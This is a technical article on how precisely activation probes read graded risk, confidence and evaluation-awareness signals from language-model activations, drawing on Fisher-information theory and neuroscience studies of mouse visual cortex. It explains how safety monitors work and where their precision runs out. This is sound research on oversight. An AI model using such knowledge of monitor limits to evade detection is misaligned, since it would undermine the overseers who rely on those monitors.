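# How precisely continuous risk and confidence signals can be read from a model's activations

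## What a monitor reads from activations, and what limits its precision

An activation monitor is a program that estimates something about an AI model's state from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input, instead of from its output text. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, monitors usually read activations from the residual stream. The residual stream has one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), which the layers read from and add to. A typical example is the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their output to a shared vector of 4,096 numbers.

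A monitor reads activations with a probe, a small model that engineers train to predict a quantity from them. A linear probe scores each token by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, and it can average those scores over a whole message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the monitors that Google runs in Gemini. Probes are attractive mostly because the language model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

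Two of the quantities a monitor estimates from activations are confidence, or how likely the model's answer is to be right, and risk. The confidence probe in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reads the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. For risk, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to pick out conversations that could lead to significant harm. A complaint that negligence on a construction site endangers everyone there should score high, while a rant about where to have dinner should score low, even if its wording is desperate.

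The remaining quantity concerns oversight, and is how strongly the model's activations mark a situation as a test rather than real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a mean-difference probe for this from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair sets the same task, framed once as an evaluation and once as a deployment. The average difference in activations between the two framings gives a direction in the residual stream, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction.

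### Why a graded score is worth having

All these probes learn from binary labels, but each outputs a numerical score. Applying a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, from which the score can't be recovered. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which changes with circumstances. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks a legitimate user than when it triggers a second check. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic. Other weights would have moved the threshold without any retraining.

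They also tried using two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to a full language model for classification. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted messages by score, sent the ones nearest the median to a more compute-intensive classifier and averaged the two scores. A review team with time for 200 conversations a day could similarly take the 200 with the highest scores. Scores also make slow drift visible. If the average risk of a service's traffic rises slowly from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale and the alarm threshold is 8, the average score will show the increase even though the number of alarms may hardly change.

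Uses like these depend on small differences between scores being meaningful. Theoretical neuroscience has studied for decades how small a difference in a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, can be read from the activity of neurons. The same question applies to a probe, with activations in place of neurons and risk in place of the stimulus.

### Signal and noise

The graded quantity is s, and the probe reads N units, meaning individual activations. For example, s could be a stakes rating from 1 to 10, of the kind McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o assign to messages. A unit's tuning curve is its mean activation as a function of s, so its value at s = 6 is the unit's average activation over all messages rated 6. The vector f(s) collects the tuning curves of all N units, and f′ collects their slopes, which measure how quickly each unit's mean activation changes with s.

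Messages with the same rating still differ in topic, language, length and tone, and their activations differ as a result. Noise is all the variation that remains when s is fixed, whatever its cause. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) call a response noisy if it varies between repeats of an identical stimulus, even if the variation comes from the deterministic dynamics of a complex system. A fully deterministic network can also be noisy in this sense, because its activations vary with features of the input other than s.

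*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes internal noise from nuisance variation. Internal noise is the variation that remains when the whole stimulus is fixed, while nuisance variation is what irrelevant features of the stimulus add when only s is fixed. Both make a reader's estimate of s less precise, so from here on both count as noise.

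The N × N noise covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its diagonal holds each unit's noise variance, and the entry Σᵢⱼ measures how much units i and j vary together around their means. Dividing that entry by the two units' noise standard deviations gives the noise correlation, ρᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ/√(ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ). Noise correlation is easily confused with signal correlation, which measures how similar the units' tuning curves are. Two units whose mean activations both rise with risk have a positive signal correlation, whatever their noise correlation.

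### The bound and its conditions

Linear Fisher information combines the slopes and the noise in one number:

I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

For a single unit, this is the squared slope divided by the noise variance. For several units with independent noise, it is the sum of those ratios. When units share noise, that sum would count some evidence twice or miss a chance to cancel an error, and the inverse of Σ corrects for this.

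By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator of s has a variance below 1/I, where I is the Fisher information. On the ten-point stakes scale, if I equals 4, the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate of the true rating is at least half a point.

The bound can be derived in a few steps for linear readers. Near some value s₀, a linear reader has the form ŝ = s₀ + w·(r − f(s₀)), where r is the vector of activations and w the vector of weights. When s rises by a small amount, the mean activations rise by f′ times that amount, so the average estimate rises by the same amount as s only if w·f′ = 1. The variance of the estimate is wᵀΣw. Under that constraint, the smallest possible variance is 1/I, and weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′ achieve it. The bound is therefore attainable, as Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013) also state in *The sign rule and beyond*, but only for a local, unbiased,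 linear reader.

*Local* means that the slopes, the noise and the best weights are those near one value of s. A unit whose activation climbs between ratings 1 and 4 and then levels off has a slope of zero at 8, so its tuning contributes nothing there. The best weights at 2 and at 8 will generally differ, but a deployed probe uses the same weights for every message. Hu and colleagues treat this case separately, using the optimal linear estimator, whose fixed weights minimise the squared error averaged over the whole range of s. A fixed probe that is unbiased near a given s is still less precise there than the bound allows if its weights are not the best ones for that neighbourhood.

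An estimator is *unbiased* if its estimates average out to the true s at each value of s. For the local bound, this only needs to hold near s₀. The bound would be false without some such condition, because a probe that always returns 5 has zero variance but is useless. Other estimators accept a little bias in exchange for much lower variance. If b′ is the rate at which the bias changes with s, the bound on the variance becomes (1 + b′)²/I, which is smaller than 1/I whenever the average estimate changes less than s does.

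The usual reason to accept bias is prior knowledge of which values of s are common. *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding* (Huang and Zhang, 2016) gives the van Trees bound, which takes this knowledge into account. For a constant I and a Gaussian prior with variance v, the squared error averaged over cases is at least 1/(I + 1/v). The prior changes this bound little when v is large, but can affect it more than the activations do when v is small.

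If I = 1 and v = 1, an unbiased reader has a mean squared error of at least 1. If a reader reaches this limit and we halve the distance of each estimate from the population mean, the variance drops to 1/4 and the squared bias averages 1/4. The total is 1/2, exactly the van Trees limit. The bias is largest for unusual messages. A message whose true risk is 3 points above the mean now gets an estimate that averages only 1.5 points above it. This seems a poor choice for a monitor meant to catch rare, dangerous messages, even though it lowers the average error.

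*Linear* readers can only use information that appears in the mean activations. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model neuron responds to an edge at a certain angle, and swapping black for white flips the sign of its response. If both versions are equally common, the positive and negative responses cancel, so the tuning curve is flat and I is zero. But the size of the response still depends on the angle, so squaring the response recovers the information that a linear reader misses.

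The full Fisher information is more general. *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (2025) defines it as the average squared derivative, with respect to s, of the log-probability of the data. It limits the precision of every unbiased estimator, linear or not. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, note that linear Fisher information is a lower bound on it. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex carry information about faces, but their linear information about faces is low because extracting the information takes sophisticated nonlinear processing. A low I in some layer of a language model is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the quantity, since the layer may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

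The formula for I does not require Gaussian noise, as *Understanding multivariate brain activity* points out, but estimating I from limited data usually requires more assumptions. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) follows standard practice in assuming Gaussian variability, the same covariance at both stimulus values, and tuning curves that are linear between them. All three assumptions could fail for language models. For example, high-stakes messages might vary more than trivial ones, which could make the covariances unequal.

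### Two units

The effect of noise correlations is easiest to see with N = 2. Give both units a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and let their noise correlation be ρ. Inverting the 2 × 2 covariance matrix and inserting it into the formula gives

I = (2 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 + ρ)

With independent noise, the information I is 2, twice that of one unit. At ρ = 0.5 it falls to 1.33, and at ρ = −0.5 it rises to 4. The best reader here averages the two activations, which cancels less of their errors when they tend to go in the same direction and more when they tend to go in opposite directions.

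If one unit's activation instead falls by 1 whenever s rises by 1, the information becomes 2/(1 − ρ), so a positive correlation increases it, and I is 4 at ρ = 0.5. The best reader now subtracts one activation from the other, which removes the noise they share and keeps the signal. Correlations therefore reduce the information when the noise pushes a pair of units in the same pattern as a real change in s would. In large populations, noise that moves all the units along f′ at once (differential correlations) can limit I no matter how many units are added.

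Hu and colleagues proved a version of this sign rule that holds for any number of units and any tuning curves. If noise and signal correlations have opposite signs for every pair, the units always carry more information than they would if their noise were independent, but if the signs match, a loss of information is certain only while the correlations are weak.

Judging a probe's prospects from pairwise correlations is risky, because the information depends on the whole of Σ and how it aligns with f′. For two units with variances of 1 and slopes of 1 and 0.5, independent noise gives I = 1.25. At ρ = 0.5, I drops to 1, which is what the steeper unit carries alone, so the other unit adds nothing. But I is back at 1.25 at ρ = 0.8 and reaches 1.84 at ρ = 0.9. With a correlation that strong, the shallower unit serves mainly as a measurement of the steeper unit's noise, which the reader can subtract.

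### From information to reported scores

Papers on monitors rarely report I. They report how well a probe separates two classes, usually as an AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The link runs through d′, the distance between the two classes of scores in units of their standard deviation. Take one group of inputs at s and another at s + δs. The scores of the best local linear reader differ by δs on average and have a standard deviation of 1/√I within each group, so

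d′ = δs·√I

When two groups are too far apart for a single slope to describe the change between them, the difference in their mean activations replaces f′δs. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* extends the information measure to coarse discriminations in a similar way, and notes that the information in two uncorrelated populations adds, whereas other measures of discrimination saturate.

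AUROC is one of the measures that saturate. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with equal variance, the difference between a random positive and a random negative score has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in units of the common standard deviation. The chance that this difference is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies the conversion, and adds the share of positive cases that a monitor would catch if it tolerated false alarms on 1% of negatives.

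| d′ | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | I needed if δs = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 33% | 3.6 |
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 50% | 5.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% | 9.0 |

Raising AUROC from 0.91 to 0.98 takes two and a half times the information, and the third column shows that the practical difference is also large. McKenzie and colleagues report that their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data and caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate on test data. These figures are roughly consistent with the Gaussian conversion, although the comparison is rough because they come from different data. Scores with heavier tails could catch far fewer cases at the same AUROC and false-alarm rate.

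Precision is the scatter of estimates at a fixed s, measured in the units of s, and is at best 1/√I. Discrimination also depends on how far apart the classes are. A reader whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1 point separates messages 1 point apart with an AUROC of 0.76 and messages 3 points apart with an AUROC of 0.98. McKenzie and colleagues removed messages with ambiguous ratings, from 4 to 7, before training and testing. This was a sensible way to get clean labels, but it widens the gap between the classes, δs, so a high AUROC on such data doesn't show how well the probe would order the messages in the middle. Real classes also contain a range of s values, which lowers d′ below δs·√I even for an ideal reader.

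Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated monitor gives a 20% chance of harm, about 20% turn out harmful. Halving every predicted probability ruins this calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor that predicts the average rate of harm for every case is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues routed the cases nearest the median score rather than those nearest a predicted probability of 0.5, because their probes were imperfectly calibrated. With enough labelled cases, engineers can repair calibration by assigning new probabilities to the scores, but this adds no information about s.

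Calibration can conflict with unbiasedness, the condition behind the Cramér–Rao bound. A graded estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over all cases with the same true s, and calibrated if it is right on average over all cases with the same reading. In the earlier example, with I = 1, a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and Gaussian noise, messages that the unbiased reader puts 3 points above the mean are on average only 1.5 points above it, because moderate messages with upward noise far outnumber extreme ones. The halved estimates are calibrated, but they understate the messages that really are extreme.

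## Motion direction in mouse visual cortex: a ceiling set by correlated noise

It seems obvious that reading more neurons should give a finer estimate of s. With independent noise it does, because every neuron with a sloping tuning curve adds to I. Shared noise can put a stop to this. Take N identical units, each with a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and let every pair have the same noise correlation ρ. The best reader averages them. The variance of the average is the sum of all the entries of Σ divided by N², and those entries are N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of ρ. The information is the inverse of that variance:

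I = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, I is 5.3 for 10 units, 9.2 for 100 and 9.9 for 1,000. As more units are added, I levels off at 1/ρ for any positive ρ. Here that limit is 10, the same information as ten independent units would give. I levels off because each unit's noise has a private part with variance 1 − ρ and a part with variance ρ that all the units share. Averaging shrinks the private part towards zero but does not reduce the shared part.

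### Varied tuning

Real neurons differ from one another, and this can remove the ceiling. Keep the noise as before, but let the slopes vary across units with mean m and variance v. Inverting Σ then gives

I = m²N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) + vN/(1 − ρ)

The first term levels off as before, but the second grows in proportion to N. With ρ = 0.1 and slopes that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, I is 14 for 100 units, 54 for 1,000 and about 450 for 10,000. The shared noise moves all units by the same amount, but a change in s moves units with steep slopes further than those with shallow ones. A reader can therefore subtract out the shared noise without losing all of the signal, as in the two-unit examples.

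In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2014) found the same two terms in a model whose neurons respond to a mixture of two stimuli. Information levelled off if all the neurons mixed the stimuli in the same proportions. Varying the proportions across neurons added a term that grew linearly with the number of neurons. The general reason, according to *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits set by the properties of neural population codes* (2022), is that noise in a varied population is much less likely to have the same shape as the signal.

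*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) gives a formula for how much I grows when one unit is added. The new unit's noise correlations with the existing units imply a slope at which it would be redundant. The gain in I is the squared difference between its actual slope and that redundant slope, divided by the part of its noise variance that can't be predicted from the other units, so the gain is never negative. Even a unit with a flat tuning curve can add information if its noise is correlated with the other units' noise. For identical units, the redundant slope approaches the actual slope as N grows, so each new unit adds less than the last.

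### Differential correlations

Varied tuning helps only to the extent that the noise has a different pattern from f′. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, concluded that a single kind of noise correlation limits information in large populations. They called it differential correlations, because its strength for each pair of neurons is proportional to the product of the derivatives of their tuning curves. To see its effect, split the noise covariance in two:

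Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Here Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, and ε sets the size of the differential part. A small change in s moves the mean activations along f′, so the differential part is the same noise that would arise if s jittered from trial to trial with variance ε. No reader of these units can distinguish that jitter from a real change in s.

Let I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′ be the information the units would carry without the differential part. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term like ε f′f′ᵀ, yields

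Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ − ε Σ₀⁻¹f′f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹/(1 + εI₀)

Multiplying by f′ᵀ on the left and f′ on the right gives I = I₀ − εI₀²/(1 + εI₀), which simplifies to

I = I₀/(1 + εI₀), or equivalently 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

The second form shows that the two sources of variance add. More units can push 1/I₀ towards zero, but ε remains, so the information I can't exceed 1/ε. The identical units are a special case in which f′ is a vector of ones, the shared noise lies exactly along f′, and ε equals ρ.

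The original proof that only differential correlations can impose a limit on information covered particular kinds of covariance. Moosavi and colleagues extended it to random samples of any fixed population. They proved that if information rises towards a finite limit I∞ as the sample grows, the noise covariance must contain a differential part with ε = 1/I∞.

The differential part of the noise correlations can limit information even when it is tiny. Suppose that each unit alone has an information of 0.1 and that ε is 0.02, which puts the ceiling at 50. The differential part then contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the noise correlation between two units with slopes of the same sign. An estimate of one correlation from 400 trials has a standard error of about 0.05, which is 25 times as large. Other shared noise, such as fluctuations in arousal, can easily produce correlations far above 0.002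 without limiting information. Lower average correlations therefore do not guarantee more information, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues stress, because removing harmless correlations without reducing ε leaves the ceiling unchanged.

Researchers have looked for the differential pattern directly. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information for binocular depth discrimination* reports that the product of two neurons' slopes predicted their noise correlation, even after adjustment for firing rates and differences between days. The differential part was weaker over longer timescales. This suggests that differential correlations are present, but neurons with similar tuning tend to share many kinds of noise, so the pattern alone can't determine the size of ε.

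An obvious source of differential noise is the input to cortex. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and so inherit its noise along with its signal. Yang and colleagues add that input noise passes through the same pathway as the signal. If noise in the eye on one trial makes a grating look 2° clockwise of its true angle, every cortical neuron downstream responds as if the grating were at that shifted angle. Reading more cortical neurons gives a more precise estimate of the shifted angle but doesn't correct the 2° error.

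### Recording hundreds of neurons at once

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) looked for ε's effect on how information grows with N, because ε is so hard to measure directly. They recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice with two-photon calcium imaging, which tracks neurons' activity through a fluorescent protein. The mice passively watched faint striped gratings that drifted for half a second in one of eight evenly spaced directions. The 16 sessions, in four mice, each recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once, 329 on average.

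In this experiment, s is the direction in which the stripes drifted. On average, 18% of the neurons were selective for direction and 48% for the stripes' orientation but not their direction. The other 34% had no clear tuning, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because untuned neurons can contribute through their noise correlations. They compared directions 45° apart, using the version of I for coarse discriminations, and corrected their estimates for the bias from having a limited number of trials. Each direction had at least as many repeats as there were neurons.

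To test the effect of the noise correlations, they shuffled the order of same-direction trials separately for each neuron. This preserves each neuron's tuning curve and noise variance but destroys the noise correlations. In the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to N. In the real data, each additional neuron contributed less on average than the one before, and the total information was lower. The share of correct discriminations would have hidden this difference because it saturates, as AUROC does.

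The researchers also converted information, I, into a discrimination threshold, the angle between two directions at which an ideal linear reader would tell them apart 80% of the time. For Gaussian estimates, this is Φ⁻¹(0.8)·√(2/I). In the example session, the recorded neurons gave a threshold of about 15.2°, or an I of about 20 with angles in radians. Behavioural experiments in mice have found thresholds from 6.6° to as much as 40°, but they used different stimuli, so the comparison only checks the order of magnitude.

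### The straight line and its intercept

To estimate the ceiling, Kafashan and colleagues assumed that the information without differential noise grows by a constant amount c per neuron, so that I₀ = cN. With I_N for the information in N neurons and I∞ for 1/ε, the earlier result becomes

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

A plot of 1/I_N against 1/N should then be a straight line with slope 1/c. Adding neurons moves a point to the left, and the line meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. If information grew linearly without a ceiling, the line would pass through the origin.

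The measured points lay almost exactly on a line in every session. The intercept was about 0.023 squared radians both in the example session and on average, and it was significantly above zero for every pair of directions the researchers tested. That intercept corresponds to an I∞ of about 43 and a threshold of about 10°. On this fit, an unlimited number of neurons would lower the example session's threshold only from about 15° to about 10°.

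The points in such a plot aren't independent, since larger groups of neurons contain the smaller ones, which makes the line look more certain than it is. The main analysis instead fitted the increase in information with each added neuron, because these increases are statistically independent. A model with a ceiling fitted better than unlimited linear growth for almost all pairs of directions. The linear model did better on the shuffled data, so the method doesn't always find a ceiling. In the example session, though, the margin was narrow, at −531.6 against −529.3 on a model-comparison score where lower is better.

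No finite population reaches I∞, so the useful question is how many neurons come close. Setting I_N to 0.95·I∞ gives

1/(cN) = (1/0.95 − 1)/I∞ = 1/(19·I∞)

and therefore N₉₅ = 19·I∞/c. The last few percent are expensive: half of the ceiling takes only I∞/c neurons, but 99% takes 99 times as many. The estimates of N₉₅ were in the tens of thousands. Mouse V1 has roughly 283,000 to 655,500 neurons, so a fraction of them would hold nearly all the linear information about direction.

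Two more mice saw gratings at both 10% and 25% contrast. In four sessions, the recorded information was higher at 25% contrast for most pairs of directions, and in three of those sessions the estimated ceiling, I∞, was higher too. N₉₅ grew much more slowly than the ceiling, in proportion to I∞ raised to a power of about 0.28. If the ceiling tripled, a population that captured 95% of the information at low contrast would still capture 93% at high contrast.

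A small set of neurons that works well for one pair of directions is poorly suited to reading s over its whole range. About 30% of the recorded neurons, selected for one pair, held 90% of the recorded information about that pair but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. When Kafashan and colleagues ranked neurons by their usefulness across all directions, they needed about as many as when they ordered them randomly.

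### Loud and quiet noise dimensions

The noise in a population is stronger in some directions of activity space than in others. Principal component analysis finds a set of perpendicular dimensions in which the noise is uncorrelated, and ranks them by variance. Information is then a sum over these dimensions:

I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ/λᵢ

where λᵢ is the noise variance along dimension i and θᵢ is the angle between that dimension and f′. (Here the large Σ is an ordinary sum.) A dimension contributes a lot if it contains much of the signal or has little noise.

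Most of the signal in mouse V1 lies in the noisiest dimensions. Kafashan and colleagues found that 7.4% of the dimensions accounted for 90% of the squared length of f′, the change in mean response with motion direction, and 37.6% accounted for 90% of the noise variance. But it took 86.7% of the dimensions to capture 90% of the information about direction. The dimensions that accounted for 90% of the noise variance contained only 58.9% of that information.

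A two-dimensional example makes this less surprising. Suppose the noise variance is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and 90% of the squared signal lies in the first. If the total squared signal |f′|² is 1, the first dimension contributes 0.9/100 = 0.009 to the information and the second contributes 0.1/1 = 0.1, so the second provides 92% of the information from 10% of the signal. This is why Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke distinguish the directions in which mean activity changes from the directions that are informative. The two coincide if the noise is equally strong in all directions but generally differ otherwise. Analyses often begin by reducing data to its most variable dimensions, which would discard about 40% of the information in the mouse data.

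Neither the strong alignment of f′ with noisy dimensions nor the wide spread of information proves a ceiling exists. Both are compatible with one, since differential noise adds variance along f′ and so tends to turn the noisiest dimensions towards it. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy of hippocampal spatial representations* uses the same squared cosines to study how the hippocampus represents an animal's position, because information is expected to level off sooner when the larger noise dimensions line up with the signal.

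### Correlations that improve the code

Other work finds that noise correlations can help enormously. In a model by Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2013), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, half of the neurons fire more for one stimulus and half for the other, so the signal is the difference between the two pools' activity. Positive correlations within a pool add noise to that difference, while positive correlations across the pools cancel some of it. In the symmetric version, the error rate falls roughly exponentially with N/Δ, where Δ is proportional to

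2(1 − c₁₁) + N(c₁₁ − c₁₂)

and c₁₁ and c₁₂ are the correlations within and across pools. If c₁₁ is larger by a fixed amount, Δ grows with N and the error rate levels off, which is the familiar ceiling. If c₁₂ is slightly larger, Δ can approach zero and the error rate collapses. With 100 neurons and c₁₁ = 0.01, this happens as c₁₂ nears 0.03. Both are realistic values, and in populations of fewer than 100 neurons the model's correlations reduced the error rate by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Random differences between neurons reduced it by about another factor of five on average.

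Hu and colleagues searched numerically for the best noise correlations in a model of 20 neurons with varied tuning. Once they allowed strong enough correlations, the neurons carried as much information as they would have without noise.

These results are consistent with the bound because they describe covariances with little or no noise along f′. Adding any differential part would bring back the limit of 1/ε. The results are also difficult to extend to graded quantities. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry's two pools discriminate between one pair of stimuli or stimulus categories. For a quantity like drift direction, f′ points in different directions of activity space at different values of s, so a fixed pattern of correlations that cancels noise at one value may add to it at another.

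Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, used mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about s from observing the activity, taken over the whole range of s and not just near one value. In their recordings from rat retina, positive noise correlations between neighbouring cells reduced the mutual information for a flickering checkerboard but increased it for randomly moving disks, although the signal correlations for the disks were also positive. In their theory, noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlations reduce mutual information when they are weak and increase it above a threshold, which is no higher than the signal correlation.

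Mahuas and colleagues then simulated two neurons with differential correlations, the supposed worst case. As the correlations got stronger, Fisher information fell and mutual information rose. They attribute this to the way the mean responses follow a curved path as s changes. At a fixed noise level per neuron, a stronger correlation increases the noise along the path and reduces it across the path. This makes nearby values of s harder to tell apart, and Fisher information measures only how well nearby values can be told apart. But because the path bends, the responses to distant values of s lie off to the side, where there is now less noise, so a reader is less likely to confuse them.

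Whether noise correlations help therefore depends partly on which errors matter. Fisher information is the relevant measure of fine precision around a given s, and differential correlations always reduce it. But a user who mainly wants to avoid confusing very different values of s might welcome them.

The effect of noise correlations also depends on what the neurons encode. Mahuas and colleagues expect them to reduce information about a simple quantity such as the angle of a grating, because neighbouring neurons then have strong signal correlations, and to increase information about rich stimuli such as natural images, where signal correlations are weak. In their model of 49 retinal cells, noise correlations nearly doubled the information about small and medium-sized squares of a checkerboard and reduced it by less than 10% for the largest squares. The drift direction in the mouse experiment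 is a single number, so their theory would predict the loss seen there.

### What the extrapolation to infinite N assumes

I∞ describes a hypothetical, infinitely large population of neurons with the same statistics as the few hundred recorded. The estimate assumes that the recorded neurons are representative and that ε and c stay constant as the population grows. Kafashan and colleagues also tried a model in which I₀ at first grows faster than linearly, but it fitted worse. They acknowledge that information could in principle resume linear growth beyond the range they recorded, and that only recording every relevant neuron could rule this out.

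Moosavi and colleagues object that a good fit can't establish a ceiling, because I₀ might be any increasing function of N. Suppose that information grew as √N. At 200 and 400 neurons, 1/I would be 0.071 and 0.050. Plotted against 1/N, a straight line through those two points meets the vertical axis at 0.029, implying a ceiling of 34 that doesn't exist. Over a wide range of N, the points would visibly bend, so the near-perfect lines in the mouse data are evidence against a pure square-root law for groups of up to a few hundred neurons, but much weaker evidence about groups of 50,000.

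Moosavi and colleagues tested for a ceiling in another team's much larger recordings, which covered 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice. The gratings were still tilted between 43° and 47°. In these data, the variance of the noisiest dimensions and the squared length of f′ both grow in proportion to N. The signal in any one of these dimensions therefore adds only a limited amount of information, and a ceiling exists only if the signal is concentrated strongly enough in them.

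The share of the signal in each dimension followed a power law, λ^γ, where a larger γ means that more of the signal lies in high-variance dimensions. For one mouse, information would have a ceiling only if γ were above 1.86, but the estimate was 1.42. Information in that mouse would grow with the number of neurons, N, roughly as N^0.52. The estimates for all five mice were below their critical values, even after correcting for the limited number of trials. Moosavi and colleagues conclude that noise correlations make the code redundant but do not put a ceiling on its information.

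They also suggest why some earlier studies found a ceiling. When they simulated a population with unlimited information and applied a dimension-reduction method from a previous study of V1, the information appeared to level off because the method had discarded the quiet dimensions. That criticism doesn't apply to the main analysis by Kafashan and colleagues, which used all the dimensions.

The newer result is also an extrapolation, based on a γ estimated from groups of at most 2,500 neurons. In simulations, the method became unreliable when the true γ was large, and its estimates drifted towards the boundary between the two regimes. Kafashan and colleagues had already pointed out that the large V1 recordings in an earlier analysis came from a microscope that scanned ten times more slowly than theirs. Slow scanning adds recording noise, which delays saturation.

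The two accounts differ a great deal at the size of a real V1. Under the N^0.52 law, going from 20,000 to 300,000 neurons would quadruple the information and so halve the standard deviation of the best estimate. If N₉₅ were 20,000, the same step would add only about 5% to the information. Both teams accept that V1 can't hold more information about the grating than the eye supplies, but they disagree about whether noise correlations impose a tighter limit.

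Kafashan and colleagues say a direct test would need about as many repeats of each stimulus as there are neurons. At their rate of one grating per second, showing each of two directions 20,000 times would take 11 hours, but their sessions lasted a little over two hours.

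## Object position in an image network: where noise comes from in a deterministic system

A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same grating, but a trained network run twice on the same input computes the same activations, apart from rounding. This seems like a serious objection to borrowing the theory, because without variation there is no noise, so Σ is zero, I is infinite, and a probe should be able to read anything exactly.

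Noise here means variation at a fixed s, not at a fixed input, and a monitor gets a different input nearly every time. *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where all the noise enters with the input, and measured how much information about s remains in each layer.

### Dim images of a moving figure

The object was a small "space invader" on an opaque slide. A motor moved it sideways to 13 positions 0.3 µm apart, and s is its horizontal position. The researchers dimmed the light and cut the exposure to 10 µs, until the camera's readout noise was much larger than the signal. The noise had a standard deviation of about 15 units per pixel and the signal in a bright pixel was about 2 units, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13%.

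A plain feedforward network took the 432 pixel values of each cropped image and reduced them, layer by layer, to a single estimate of the object's position. Camera noise, like noise in the eye, passes through the network along with the signal, so it reappears in every layer as differential correlations.

To measure I at the central position, Weimar and colleagues used 150,000 further images at each of the three middle positions. They estimated the slopes f′ from the difference between a layer's mean activations at the outer two positions, and Σ from the scatter of activations at a fixed position. They then put both into the formula for linear Fisher information, correcting for the limited sample.

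To find out how much information a linear reader misses, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix to get a larger set of numbers. They then multiplied the negative numbers by 0.7, added a little noise and computed the linear information of the result. They repeated this with larger and larger sets until the linear information stopped rising. The expansion makes existing information about s available to a linear reader, but can't create any, because it uses only the activations.

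For example, suppose x is a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation s. The mean of x is zero whatever s is, so the linear information is zero. Now suppose the reader is given both φ(x) and φ(−x), where φ multiplies negative numbers by 0.7 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their sum is 0.3|x|, and its mean rises with s. At s = 1, the linear information in these two numbers is (2/π)/(1 − 2/π) = 1.75, out of a full Fisher information of 2. Weimar and colleagues tested their method on 50 such values at once, which have a full information of 100, and the linear information rose from zero towards 100.

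The camera data hardly needed the expansion. In most layers, and in the images themselves, linear information was already close to the full amount.

### Training, range and overfitting

Before training, the network lost much of the information wherever a step was not invertible. A step is not invertible when a layer has fewer units than the one before it, or when the activation function maps several values to one. Training reduced these losses until about 80% of the information in the images reached the output. An unbiased estimate that uses 80% of the information has a standard deviation about 12% above the lowest possible.

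On simulated Gaussian data, nearly all the information reached the output. The shortfall on real images seems to come from the range of positions used in training. Weimar and colleagues trained more networks on narrower ranges, always measuring the information at the centre. The narrower the range, the more information reached the output, and with only the three central positions, the shortfall disappeared. A fixed probe also loses information when it has to cover a wide range.

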